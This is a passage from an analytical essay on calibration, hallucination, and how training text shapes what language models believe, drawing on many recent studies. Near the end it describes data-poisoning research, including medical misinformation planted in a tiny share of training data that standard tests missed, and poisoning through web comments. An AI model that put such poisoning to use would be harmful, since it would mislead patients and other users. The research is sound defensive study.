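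Claims made within a fiction are different, because nobody has to believe them. A model that answers "221B Baker Street" when asked where Sherlock Holmes lived is right about Arthur Conan Doyle's stories. It would be wrong only if it also believed that Holmes was a real person. Likewise, a model playing Darwin can speak of the aether without believing in it.

The two can get mixed up during training. A satirical article may look like a news report, and if a developer has removed the website's name, it might fool even a careful reader. We should then judge the resulting belief as we would belief in the toaster hoax, by asking what else in the corpus should have shown that the article was a joke.

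| False belief | Model's situation | Rough credence the evidence supports | Should the model believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis is unproved | Cutoff at end of 2024, asked in December 2026 | 0.95 | Yes |
| The Riemann hypothesis is unproved | Corpus includes the proof and the checks | Near 0 | No |
| HAWK is as strong as experts estimated | Cutoff in May 2026 | 0.8 | Yes, with some doubt |
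| The elliptic-curve seeds came from a joke phrase | Cutoff before October 2026 | 0.7 | Only as the likeliest story |
| The NSA chose the seeds to plant a weakness | Cutoff before October 2026 | Low | No |
| Alan MacMasters invented the toaster | Cutoff in 2021 | 0.8 to 0.95 | Yes |
| A certain algorithm is sound (two companies secretly know it isn't) | Corpus includes only the published literature | 0.98 | Yes |
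| People use only 10% of their brains | Any ordinary corpus | Under 0.05 | No |
| An obscure botanist was born on 14 March | Corpus gives only the year | 1/365 | No |
| Nobody can improve the attacks on weakened AES | Corpus includes years of steady improvements | Low | No |
| It is still the year of the cutoff | In use many months later | Near 0 | No |

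## How confident should a model be in claims that may be false?

The credences in the last section were rough judgments about single claims, and we can't tell from the truth of one claim whether such a judgment was right. If a model has a credence of 0.8 in HAWK's published strength and HAWK turns out to be weaker, 0.8 may still have been the right credence. We can learn more by checking many claims together. A model is calibrated if its credences match how often the claims are true, so about 80% of the claims it holds at 0.8 should be true. The statistician Philip Dawid explained this in 1982 with the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain.

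If a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 1,000 claims a credence of 0.9, about 100 of the claims are false. The model can't identify which 100, because it would have given a lower credence to any claim it had more reason to doubt. If only ten of the claims were false, the model would be more accurate but no longer calibrated, since its credence in each claim should have been about 0.99.

If the claims are independent, the number of false ones will nearly always be between 80 and 120. But beliefs often share a source. If 200 of the claims come from one reference book and the book is a hoax, all 200 may be false. That result wouldn't prove that a confidence of 0.9 was unreasonable.

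### Scoring credences

The usual measure of how good a set of credences is comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. The Brier score is

B = (1/n) × [(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²]

Here n is the number of claims, p is the model's credence in each claim, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and a model that gives every claim a credence of 0.5 scores 0.25. The table compares a cautious model with one that is certain of everything.

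| Claim | True? | Cautious model's credence | Squared error | Certain model's credence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Danube flows through Budapest | Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Oslo is farther north than Stockholm | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| Venus takes longer to rotate than to orbit the sun | Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |
| Mercury is the hottest planet | No | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
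| Brier score (average) | | | 0.125 | | 0.25 |

Both models lean the wrong way about Mercury (Venus is hotter), but the certain model pays much more for it.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a believer who wants a good score does best by reporting its real credence. If its credence is c and it reports r, its expected penalty is

c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r² = c(1 − c) + (r − c)²

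The report affects only the last term, which is smallest when r equals c. With a credence of 0.7, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21, and a claim to be certain has one of 0.30. If the penalty were the distance from the truth instead of its square, the honest report would have the higher expected penalty, 0.42 compared with 0.30.

Experimenters can get honest answers from people by paying them according to their Brier scores. Paying a language model this way works no better than the dollar bets that Herrmann and Levinstein considered. But a developer can use the Brier score as a reward in training, which changes the model's weights whether or not the model has desires.

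### Claims with no evidence either way

A model should have a credence near one half in some claims. Sky & Telescope's *What is the best educated guess for the number of stars* estimates that the Milky Way has about 200 billion stars, though this could be off by a factor of two or three. The estimate is strong evidence that there are more than 20 billion stars, but it is no evidence about whether the number is even, so an ideal reader would have a credence of almost exactly 0.5 that it is even.

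A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the claim that the number is even is unreasonable, even if the claim is true. On this one claim, the model's squared error would be 0.01, smaller than the 0.25 of the ideal reader, who assigns 0.5. But if the model assigned 0.9 to many similar claims, half of them false, its average squared error would be 0.41, while the ideal reader's would still be 0.25.

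The right level of confidence depends on how many possibilities there are and whether they are equally likely, so it isn't always one half. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked models four-option multiple-choice questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models usually gave their answer a 25% chance of being right, but they were right far more often than that. Perhaps some of the options were more typical of kiosks than others, in which case the models had evidence that they didn't take into account.

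### When does a high credence become a belief?

We often talk as if belief were all or nothing. According to the Lockean thesis, believing a claim means having a credence in it above some threshold, perhaps 0.95. In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg described a problem for this view, called the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, you should have a credence of 0.999 that any given ticket will lose. Under the Lockean thesis, you therefore believe of each ticket that it will lose. If you also believe whatever follows from your beliefs taken together, you believe that no ticket will win, although you know that one will. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a large enough lottery creates the same problem for any threshold below 1.

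David Makinson's paradox of the preface (1965), which came up earlier with the ten algorithms, has the same structure but uses ordinary, well-supported claims. If our model has a credence of 0.9 in each of its 1,000 claims, and the claims are independent, the probability that they are all true is 0.9^1000, which is less than 1 in 10^45. Even with a credence of 0.999 in each, the probability is only 37%. A model that believed each claim would be making a serious mistake if it also believed that all of them were true.

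Kyburg's own solution was to reject the idea that someone who believes each of several claims must also believe that they are all true. Other philosophers deny that we believe a ticket will lose, since our only evidence is the odds. They point out that people readily believe a newspaper's report of the winning number, even if misprints are more common than one in a thousand. Similarly, a model should have a credence of 364/365, or about 0.997, that the botanist from the last section was not born on 14 March. That is higher than the credence it should have in most of what it reads, but it would be odd to say the model had found out something about her. A third option is to reserve the word "belief" for certainty, but then a careful model would believe almost nothing.

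Kyburg's solution seems the most useful here, because the credences are consistent, as they were for the ten algorithms. A model needs a threshold only when it has to make an unqualified claim or act on one, and the right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A credence of 0.4 is enough to answer a pub quiz question, while 0.95 may be too low to state a drug dose without a warning.

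### Why pre-trained models invent facts

Plausible false statements from a language model are often called hallucinations. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that under certain conditions a well-calibrated pre-trained model has to produce some, even if everything in its training data is true.

Their result applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a restaurant called Salumeria last Tuesday. A corpus might contain a million documents, each truthfully reporting one lunch, with 200,000 of these lunches appearing in exactly one document.

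The first step is to estimate how often a new document would report a lunch that isn't in the corpus. If we remove one document at random, there is a 20% chance that its lunch appears nowhere else. A new document is in almost the same position as the removed one, so the estimate is about 20%. This method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

The second step uses calibration in a special sense. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the claims it writes with a given probability appear in real documents with the same probability on average. If real documents report unseen lunches about 20% of the time, a calibrated model must do so too.

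Finally, nothing in the corpus indicates which of the unseen lunches really happened, and there are vastly more lunches that didn't happen than lunches that did. So nearly all of that 20% will be false. With a probability of at least 99%,

H ≥ S − M − 300 × (F/N) − 7/√n

where H is the rate at which the model generates false claims, S is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of documents, M is the model's miscalibration, F is the number of facts, N is the number of possible false claims and n is the number of documents. If the model is perfectly calibrated and there are a million false lunches for each true one, H is at least 0.2 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19%. Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can't be much higher in general, because they can construct a calibrated model whose rate is no more than S.

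The proof assumes a world that doesn't change, documents drawn independently with at most one fact in each, and no prompt. Its most important assumption is that no unseen claim is much more likely than the others. It fails if Wilkins has tuna every Tuesday, because a model can learn the habit and guess correctly. Arithmetic is outside the theorem for the same reason. The titles of books and articles are mostly outside it too, since they usually appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala therefore suspect that invented references have some other cause, such as a model's limited capacity.

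They also proved a version with weaker assumptions, but *Innovation* (2026) notes that this version implies nothing when the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen claims. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found experimentally that the strength of the relationship varied a lot between models and datasets. The theorem is more useful for explaining why some falsehoods appear than for predicting how many will.

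The theorem also concerns a model's output, not its beliefs. A model that writes each of the 365 possible birthdays for our botanist equally often will nearly always write a false one, but it need not believe any of them. Kalai and Vempala cite research in which models could often detect their own hallucinations, and they consider it consistent with their result. They say that even a superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text.

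### Tests that reward guessing

An assistant could avoid most of these falsehoods by saying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to models that receive prompts and can abstain, and asked why models still state falsehoods after post-training.

Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with sorting statements into true and false. Any model that can write statements can also sort them, if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They proved that, apart from some usually small corrections, a model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in sorting a set of statements where half are true and the rest are random errors. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear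 only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

One of those corrections is for miscalibration, and the paper gives a simple reason to expect it to be small after pre-training. If a model gave too much probability overall to the statements it rated likely, scaling those probabilities down slightly would reduce its training penalty. Training tends to continue until no such adjustment helps.

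Hallucination is still avoidable. A program that looks up answers in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be very bad at predicting text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

Most tests give a model no reason to abstain. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains when unsure, it scores 70. If it always guesses, it scores about 76 and makes about 24 errors. A developer who wants the higher score will prefer the model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if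 it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

They propose that each question should state a confidence target, t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model with credence c in its answer, the expected score is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if c is greater than t. With a target of 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, so the model that always guesses would score 76 − 24 = 52 and the model that abstains would still score 70. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. This is a practical version of the threshold for unqualified statements, and it has the advantage that the model knows what the threshold is.

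The argument about grading is convincing about incentives, but it doesn't show how much of the problem they cause, since developers may not train on the scores they publish. Like the theorem, the argument is mainly about what models say rather than what they believe. If we treat every confident answer as a belief, we will count some guesses as unreasonable beliefs, so it helps to ask the model for its credence as well.

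### Why calibration is not enough

A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, as Kalai and Vempala note, but her forecasts aren't useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models. If 70 of 100 claims are true, a model that assigns 70% confidence to each is perfectly calibrated, even though it doesn't distinguish the true claims from the false ones.

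A second model gives 0.9 to 60 of the claims, of which 54 are true, and 0.4 to the other 40, of which 16 are true. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.15, while the first model's is 0.21. If both models were given the same text, the first probably failed to use evidence that the second used.

Calibration also depends on which questions the testers choose. If they replaced 30 of the true claims with false ones, the model that always assigns 70% confidence would be overconfident by 30 percentage points, even though the model hadn't changed. A model that is overconfident about medicine and underconfident about geography can also look calibrated on a test that mixes the two, because the errors cancel out.

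In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open math problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and estimate its chance for each. They excluded 13 of the problems after an audit and had the model attempt the rest. If we pick at random one problem that it settled and one that it didn't, there is about a 71% chance that it had given the settled one a higher estimate. Random estimates would give 50%, so the model had some idea of which problems were easier. But the 71% figure depends only on the order of the estimates, which would be the same if every estimate were 20 points too high.

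A more basic limitation is that calibration compares credences with the facts. A model trained on a corpus that describes a false world, where Sydney is the capital of Australia, would be very badly calibrated even if its credences perfectly fit everything it had read. Poor calibration is good evidence of unreasonable credences only when the corpus is a fair guide to the questions on the test.

### How well calibrated are recent models?

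ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 private questions with four options each. Fifty questions were of the kiosk kind, and the rest were about spatial reasoning, precise calculation, and recalling particular words from well-known books. Each model gave an answer and a percentage chance that it was right, and went through the whole test three times. One human volunteer also took it, with internet access and a minute for each question.

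The table gives some of their results. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by stated confidence and weighted by group size. The last column, calculated from their accuracy figures, gives the approximate Brier score each model would have had if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
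|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models did about as well as the volunteer, who got more questions wrong but had a better sense of which ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was no more useful than a constant 69% for every answer, and Flash-Lite's was much worse than a constant figure.

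Newer versions have mostly improved. Claude Opus's score fell from 0.191 in version 4.1 to 0.149 in 4.5 and 0.103 in 4.6. But Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, had the worst score. More reasoning also seemed to help, up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low setting, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. With one volunteer and 200 questions, small differences mean little, and developers have since released stronger models.

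Post-training is a likely source of overconfidence. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and noticeably worse afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same pattern in six more recent open models. They measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the four options in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On average, post-training and the chat format together raised accuracy from 68% to 73%, but also raised the calibration error from 0.062 to 0.220. Without the chat format, the error was still 0.193. The increase varied widely between models. The error rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in the larger Llama 3.1 model and from 0.062 to 0.421 in the smaller Gemma 3.

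They also found a form of overconfidence that we can criticize without knowing the right answers. They presented the same answer either as the model's own earlier response or as something the user had written, then asked how likely it was to be correct. Models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers asked. The researchers had supplied all four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and a model that reconsidered the question should have noticed many of the errors, even if it might reasonably trust an answer it had chosen more than a stranger's suggestion.

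How post-training affects calibration depends on what it rewards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, even small ones, are calibrated over the meanings of their answers as well as over individual tokens, and that both post-training and step-by-step reasoning can worsen this calibration. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), calibration on factual questions got worse when developers trained models on examples of reasoning and partly recovered with reinforcement learning. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training a model directly on the confidence it states. Afterward, the model gave low confidence to most of its wrong answers and reasoned as accurately as before. The researchers think that the pre-trained model already contained information about its uncertainty and that training improved how the model expressed it. If so, current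 assistants seem overconfident partly because they report more confidence than they have.

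## How does training text decide which falsehoods a model takes in?

Post-training affects how confidently a model states its beliefs, but most of what it believes about the world comes from pre-training. Ordinary training text has no labels marking which sentences are true. If a model still ends up with mostly true beliefs, true sentences must differ from false ones in ways that affect prediction. They may appear more often, agree better with other text, or turn up in different kinds of document. An ideal reader would use these clues too, but might not give them the same weight as training does.

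### Imitating common mistakes

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, distinguished two reasons a model might give a false answer. It may have learned its training text badly, as when GPT-3 answered 14,812 when asked for 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). Or it may have learned the text well, including the mistakes people make in it. They called a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if the training text made it likely. They expected larger models to make fewer arithmetic mistakes but produce more imitative falsehoods.

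To test this, they wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of them, while a person with internet access was truthful on 94% of a sample of 250. To make the test hard for models, the researchers had thrown out questions that GPT-3 consistently got right. But the scoring was lenient, because "No comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

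Larger models often did worse. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you can't see anything in it, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that didn't involve a misconception, which suggests that they had learned the superstitions.

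That pattern has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update from the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. Post-training explains part of the change, because chat models score well above base models of similar ability. But base models now also seem to improve with size.

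In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compared 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, TruthfulQA scores fell as models grew and then began to rise. The turning point varied from about 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another. In two families trained on carefully selected text, Phi and Qwen3, scores didn't fall at any size tested, although Amin can't separate the effect of the text from other changes in training.

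High scores on this benchmark warrant some caution. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that simple rules that ignore the question could pick the right option in the original multiple-choice version 79.6% of the time. The 2025 update replaced that version with a choice between two answers, but according to *judging by the cover*, features such as word count and hedging still help distinguish true answers from false ones.

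It is also unclear how many of GPT-3's false answers were beliefs. Changing the prompt significantly changed how truthful it was, so some answers probably depended on the kind of writer it was imitating. A larger model may be better at imitating both superstitious and careful writers, which would help explain why scores fell at first and later recovered.

### When half the solutions are wrong

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what text GPT-3 was trained on, so TruthfulQA can't show why a model learns one falsehood and not another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on text in which half of the answers were wrong. The main corpus had 5,000 mathematical problems, such as factoring and differentiation, and each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in one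 version of the corpus, while in another all the errors for a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

The obvious way to measure a preference for the truth is to check whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than an incorrect one. But this is misleading when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong solutions, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives the correct one a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one about 0.04. The correct solution easily beats any single rival, although the model expects an error half the time. Krestnikov therefore added up all the possible errors:

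share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(error 1) + … + P(error n)]

For the model in this example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. A higher share means the model gives the correct solution more probability than expected from its frequency in the corpus.

| Errors in the training text | Size of model (parameters) | Share for the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 86 million | 59.0% |
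| One consistent false rule | 86 million | 48.8% |
| Random | 418 million to 3.08 billion | 54.5–56.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 418 million to 3.08 billion | 49.3–50.7% |
| Varied, but following a pattern the model can learn | 418 million to 3.08 billion | 43.1–44.7% |

With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model showed a modest preference for the correct solution. Comparing the correct solution with only the error that appeared in the corpus would have given 77.6%, about three times as far above 50% as the actual result. With one consistent false rule, the model showed no preference. The 48.8% is slightly low only because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When both solutions were the same length, the share was 49.3%.

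In the last row of the table, the error in each problem depended on the final digit of one of its numbers, so the model could learn to predict the error. The share fell below 50%, but the correct solution was still more probable than the particular error the pattern produced. Krestnikov can't tell whether the model had moved towards the false system or just become less sure of the true one.

The results for models below 86 million parameters are harder to interpret because very small models assign a lot of probability to solutions that never appeared in training. Their shares with random errors ranged from 18.6% to 44.1%. On a second corpus, the preference for correct solutions appeared in models with as few as 12 million parameters.

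Krestnikov no longer claims to have shown the explanation that the paper's title refers to, which is that training favours compact descriptions of the data. A model can store one true rule in little space but has to memorize random errors one by one, so the more information a false system requires, the more strongly training should favour the truth. In an early experiment that seemed to support this, replacing one false rule with two raised the share of comparisons in which the correct solution beat a single error from 47% to 79%. This happened because the two rules split the probability of an error between two wrong solutions. The correct solution's share of the probability hardly moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

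Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the errors. The revised paper also drops the claims that consistent errors push the correct solution below chance and that the preference for truth appears at every model size. Even the result for consistent rules has an exception. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication in each solution, the share was 55.6% in the largest of the original models, so consistency isn't the only thing that matters.

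### Would an ideal reader do better?

An ideal reader with only this corpus might do no better than 50%, so that share is not necessarily a failure. If someone who knew no mathematics read two complete and consistent systems equally often and could not test them any other way, they would have little reason to favour either.

The share also measures which text a model expects, which can differ from what it believes. When the errors are random, an ideal reader would soon notice that half of the solutions follow a rule and the others don't, and would be almost certain that the rule was right. But the reader would still give the next solution a 50% chance of being wrong, so the share would be 50%. So 59% isn't a credence, and a higher share isn't always more reasonable.

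The contrast still matters for ordinary corpora, because popular misconceptions are more like a consistent false rule than random errors. Suppose 60 pages give the right date for a battle and 40 give wrong ones. If the 40 are misprints, they probably give many different dates, and the right one stands out. If they all repeat the same legend, the right date may have only its majority in its favour. People who deliberately spread a falsehood can make all their pages agree, so a filter that looks for disagreement between pages would miss them.

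Krestnikov found something similar with Wikipedia. A fixed set of substitutions changed the names in half of the paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on the mixture preferred the original paragraph in only 46–49% of comparisons. In the mathematical corpora, the model strongly preferred consistent errors once they were in the majority. It preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when these errors made up 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when they made up 80%.

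These models are far smaller than commercial ones, about which Krestnikov makes no claims. Real text also contains clues that the artificial corpora lacked. For example, a legend about a battle may conflict with the dates of a king's reign, or it may appear mostly on carelessly written pages, and a model could learn which pages are reliable.

### Learning which sources to trust

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can learn this during training. The names of famous people were replaced with meaningless strings. The training text included definitions, such as one stating that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra, and separate questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. One tag marked reliable definitions, which always matched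 the answers, so the answers about xyz described a queen. The other tag marked definitions that never matched the answers. If one of these defined "abc" as Socrates, the answers about abc would be false of Socrates.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new strings, with no questions or answers about them, and then asked it about those strings. A model with 2.8 billion parameters answered more accurately about strings that had the reliable tag. If it had learned nothing about the tags, it should have absorbed both sets of definitions equally well. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs.

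This is surprising because nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It weakened when each training update used more examples, though the models' overall performance also fell. The researchers suspect that updates from reliable definitions come to push the weights in the same direction as updates from the matching answers, but they don't have a full explanation.

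An ideal reader would have relied on the tags much more than the model did. It would not have trusted a new definition from a source that had been wrong every time, but the model still learned from such definitions. When the tags were only 95% reliable, the model gave more weight to the tag than to whether a definition fitted the answers, so it sometimes trusted a usually reliable source over direct evidence that the source was wrong in that case. Oddly, when asked directly for the person's name, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag.

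*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) used sources that looked more like real ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no outlet attached, and a fixed proportion of these agreed with TechNews. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

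| How often TechNews was right | How often the model gave TechNews's description |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

If TechNews is right 75% of the time, an ideal reader who has to choose one description should always choose TechNews's, but with a credence of only 0.75. The model came close to making the right choice, but the test covered only recall and didn't measure the model's confidence. When Berglund and colleagues tried to get a model to act on the more reliable source's description, for example by answering in German, the early results were inconclusive.

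*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the models in both experiments infer explanations for patterns in text. If one outlet's descriptions keep matching other text, a good explanation is that the outlet is reliable, and the model then treats what the outlet says next as reliable too. This account fits the results, but the experiments don't show that models reason this way.

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) gives a clearer comparison with ideal reasoning. Researchers trained small networks on a numerical prediction task in which each prompt could include a description of the task as well as worked examples. The description was right 90%, 99% or 100% of the time, depending on the network. The rules of probability determine how many examples a reliable description should be worth, and the networks came close to this number. In the worst case, they treated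 a description as worth 14.3 examples instead of 16.1. But when the researchers changed how reliable the descriptions were after training, the networks kept giving them the same weight. This seems reasonable, because the networks couldn't have detected the change from the description alone, but it means that a model may keep trusting a source that has become less reliable.

In all these experiments the sources had clear labels. Ordinary training text usually doesn't, as *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out, so a model has to tell sources apart mainly by style. It also often sees documents one at a time, which makes them harder to compare. It might therefore trust a well-written hoax as much as an encyclopedia, and trust a scientist's hasty but accurate forum post less than it should.

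### How often a claim appears

Repetition strongly affects what a model remembers, whatever the model learns about sources. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. This relationship appears early in pre-training and then gets stronger.

An ideal reader would do this too, up to a point. Without other evidence, a claim made by many people is more likely to be true than one made by few. But as we saw with copied sources, 10,000 copies of one report shouldn't count for much more than the report itself. A recall study can't show whether a model distinguishes copies from independent reports, because it measures only how often facts appear, whatever their origin.

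Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested what happens when a model that already knows a fact reads many statements to the contrary. They continued the training of four Qwen2.5 models on text about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France. Some of the text gave the right answer and some gave a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille. The researchers varied the proportion that was wrong:

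| Proportion of the new text that was wrong | How often models favoured the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

The models mostly switched from one answer to the other rather than becoming undecided. A model's preference for the right answer tended to stay steady for a long time and then quickly reverse. When all the new text was wrong, many preferences had visibly shifted after about 100,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of the amount used in pre-training.

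An ideal reader would have resisted for much longer. The original corpus must have contained an enormous number of pages that named or implied Paris as the capital of France, and these are still evidence even though the reader saw them first. A sudden run of pages naming Marseille instead should, if anything, make the reader suspicious of those pages. Later text deserves more weight on facts that change, such as who is prime minister, but the facts also included the square root of 49, which can't change. Churina and colleagues also found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialized ones, although an ideal reader would have the most evidence for the common ones.

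The training text consisted only of statements about these facts, so the results probably exaggerate what happens when a developer updates a model with ordinary text. But they show that a model's beliefs depend on the order of its evidence in a way that is hard to defend. Two models that read the same pages in different orders ought to reach the same conclusions, unless the order indicates which pages are more reliable or up to date.

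Repetition within a prompt can also mislead a model. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting claims from invented sources. The models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media, which is usually sensible. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could alone reverse this preference. The reversal was unreasonable because repeating a claim adds no evidence.

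A model may judge a source's reliability correctly but fail to use that judgment. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates this failure from misjudging the source's reliability. Failing to use a correct judgment may be common. In *ConflictScore* (2026), asking a model to assess how trustworthy its retrieved documents were before it revised its answers raised its TruthfulQA score only from 85.03 to 85.19. The score was already fairly high, though, so there may have been little left to gain.

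### Retractions and planted errors

Frequency also helps explain why the models in Thelwall's study missed so many retractions. As with the museum's fossil, pages that repeat a withdrawn finding can far outnumber those that report its withdrawal. A model trained to predict this text gets much more practice at repeating the finding than at reporting its withdrawal, and the prediction task does not directly require it to apply the retraction to every page that depends on the study.

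A small amount of false text can have an effect even without a gap like this. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a study in *Nature Medicine*, replaced some of a model's training text with medical misinformation. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing 0.001% of the training data was enough to make the model more likely to spread medical errors, and vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The damaged models did as well as before on standard medical tests, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the damage.

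In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens. Those tokens may be a much larger share of the text about a particular vaccine, and that share is what matters for beliefs about the vaccine. An attacker therefore needs less false text when a subject has less coverage. For an obscure subject with no other coverage, believing the planted text might even be reasonable, as with the toaster hoax. But any large corpus contains plenty of good evidence about vaccines, so a reasonable model's beliefs about their safety should hardly have changed.

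An attacker also has to get the text into the corpus. One way is to post it in public comment sections on other people's websites. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a method for estimating how much of this text survives when developers collect and clean web pages, and concluded that such attacks are feasible. Comments also pose a problem for a model that judges text by where it appears, since a stranger's comment may be on the same page as a careful news report.

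### What filtering can and can't do

Developers already filter their training text, and the results for Phi and Qwen3 suggest that careful selection can help even small models avoid common misconceptions. But Churina and colleagues note that most filters target things like spam and toxic language. A calm, well-written page that gives the wrong capital for a country would pass. Removing it would require a filter that checks facts, and on disputed questions such a filter would impose its designer's opinion.

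Filtering false claims out of training text can also remove the corrections. A page debunking the myth that people use only 10% of their brains has to mention the myth, so a crude filter may delete it along with pages that assert the myth. Suppose 600 pages in a corpus assert the myth and 400 correct it. If a filter deletes 90% of the pages that mention it, 60 assertions and 40 corrections remain. The ratio is the same, but the model is now less likely to remember any of the corrections. A better filter might delete 90% of the assertions and only 25% of the corrections, leaving 60 assertions and 300 corrections.

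Even a filter that deleted every assertion and every correction of the myth would have drawbacks. The model would not believe the myth after training, but it would have no defeater ready when a user mentioned it. It would also have fewer chances to learn which sources are unreliable. In the experiments with tags and news outlets, models learned which sources to trust by seeing some of them turn out to be wrong. A model can't learn this from a corpus without errors, and it will encounter plenty of errors later in its prompts.

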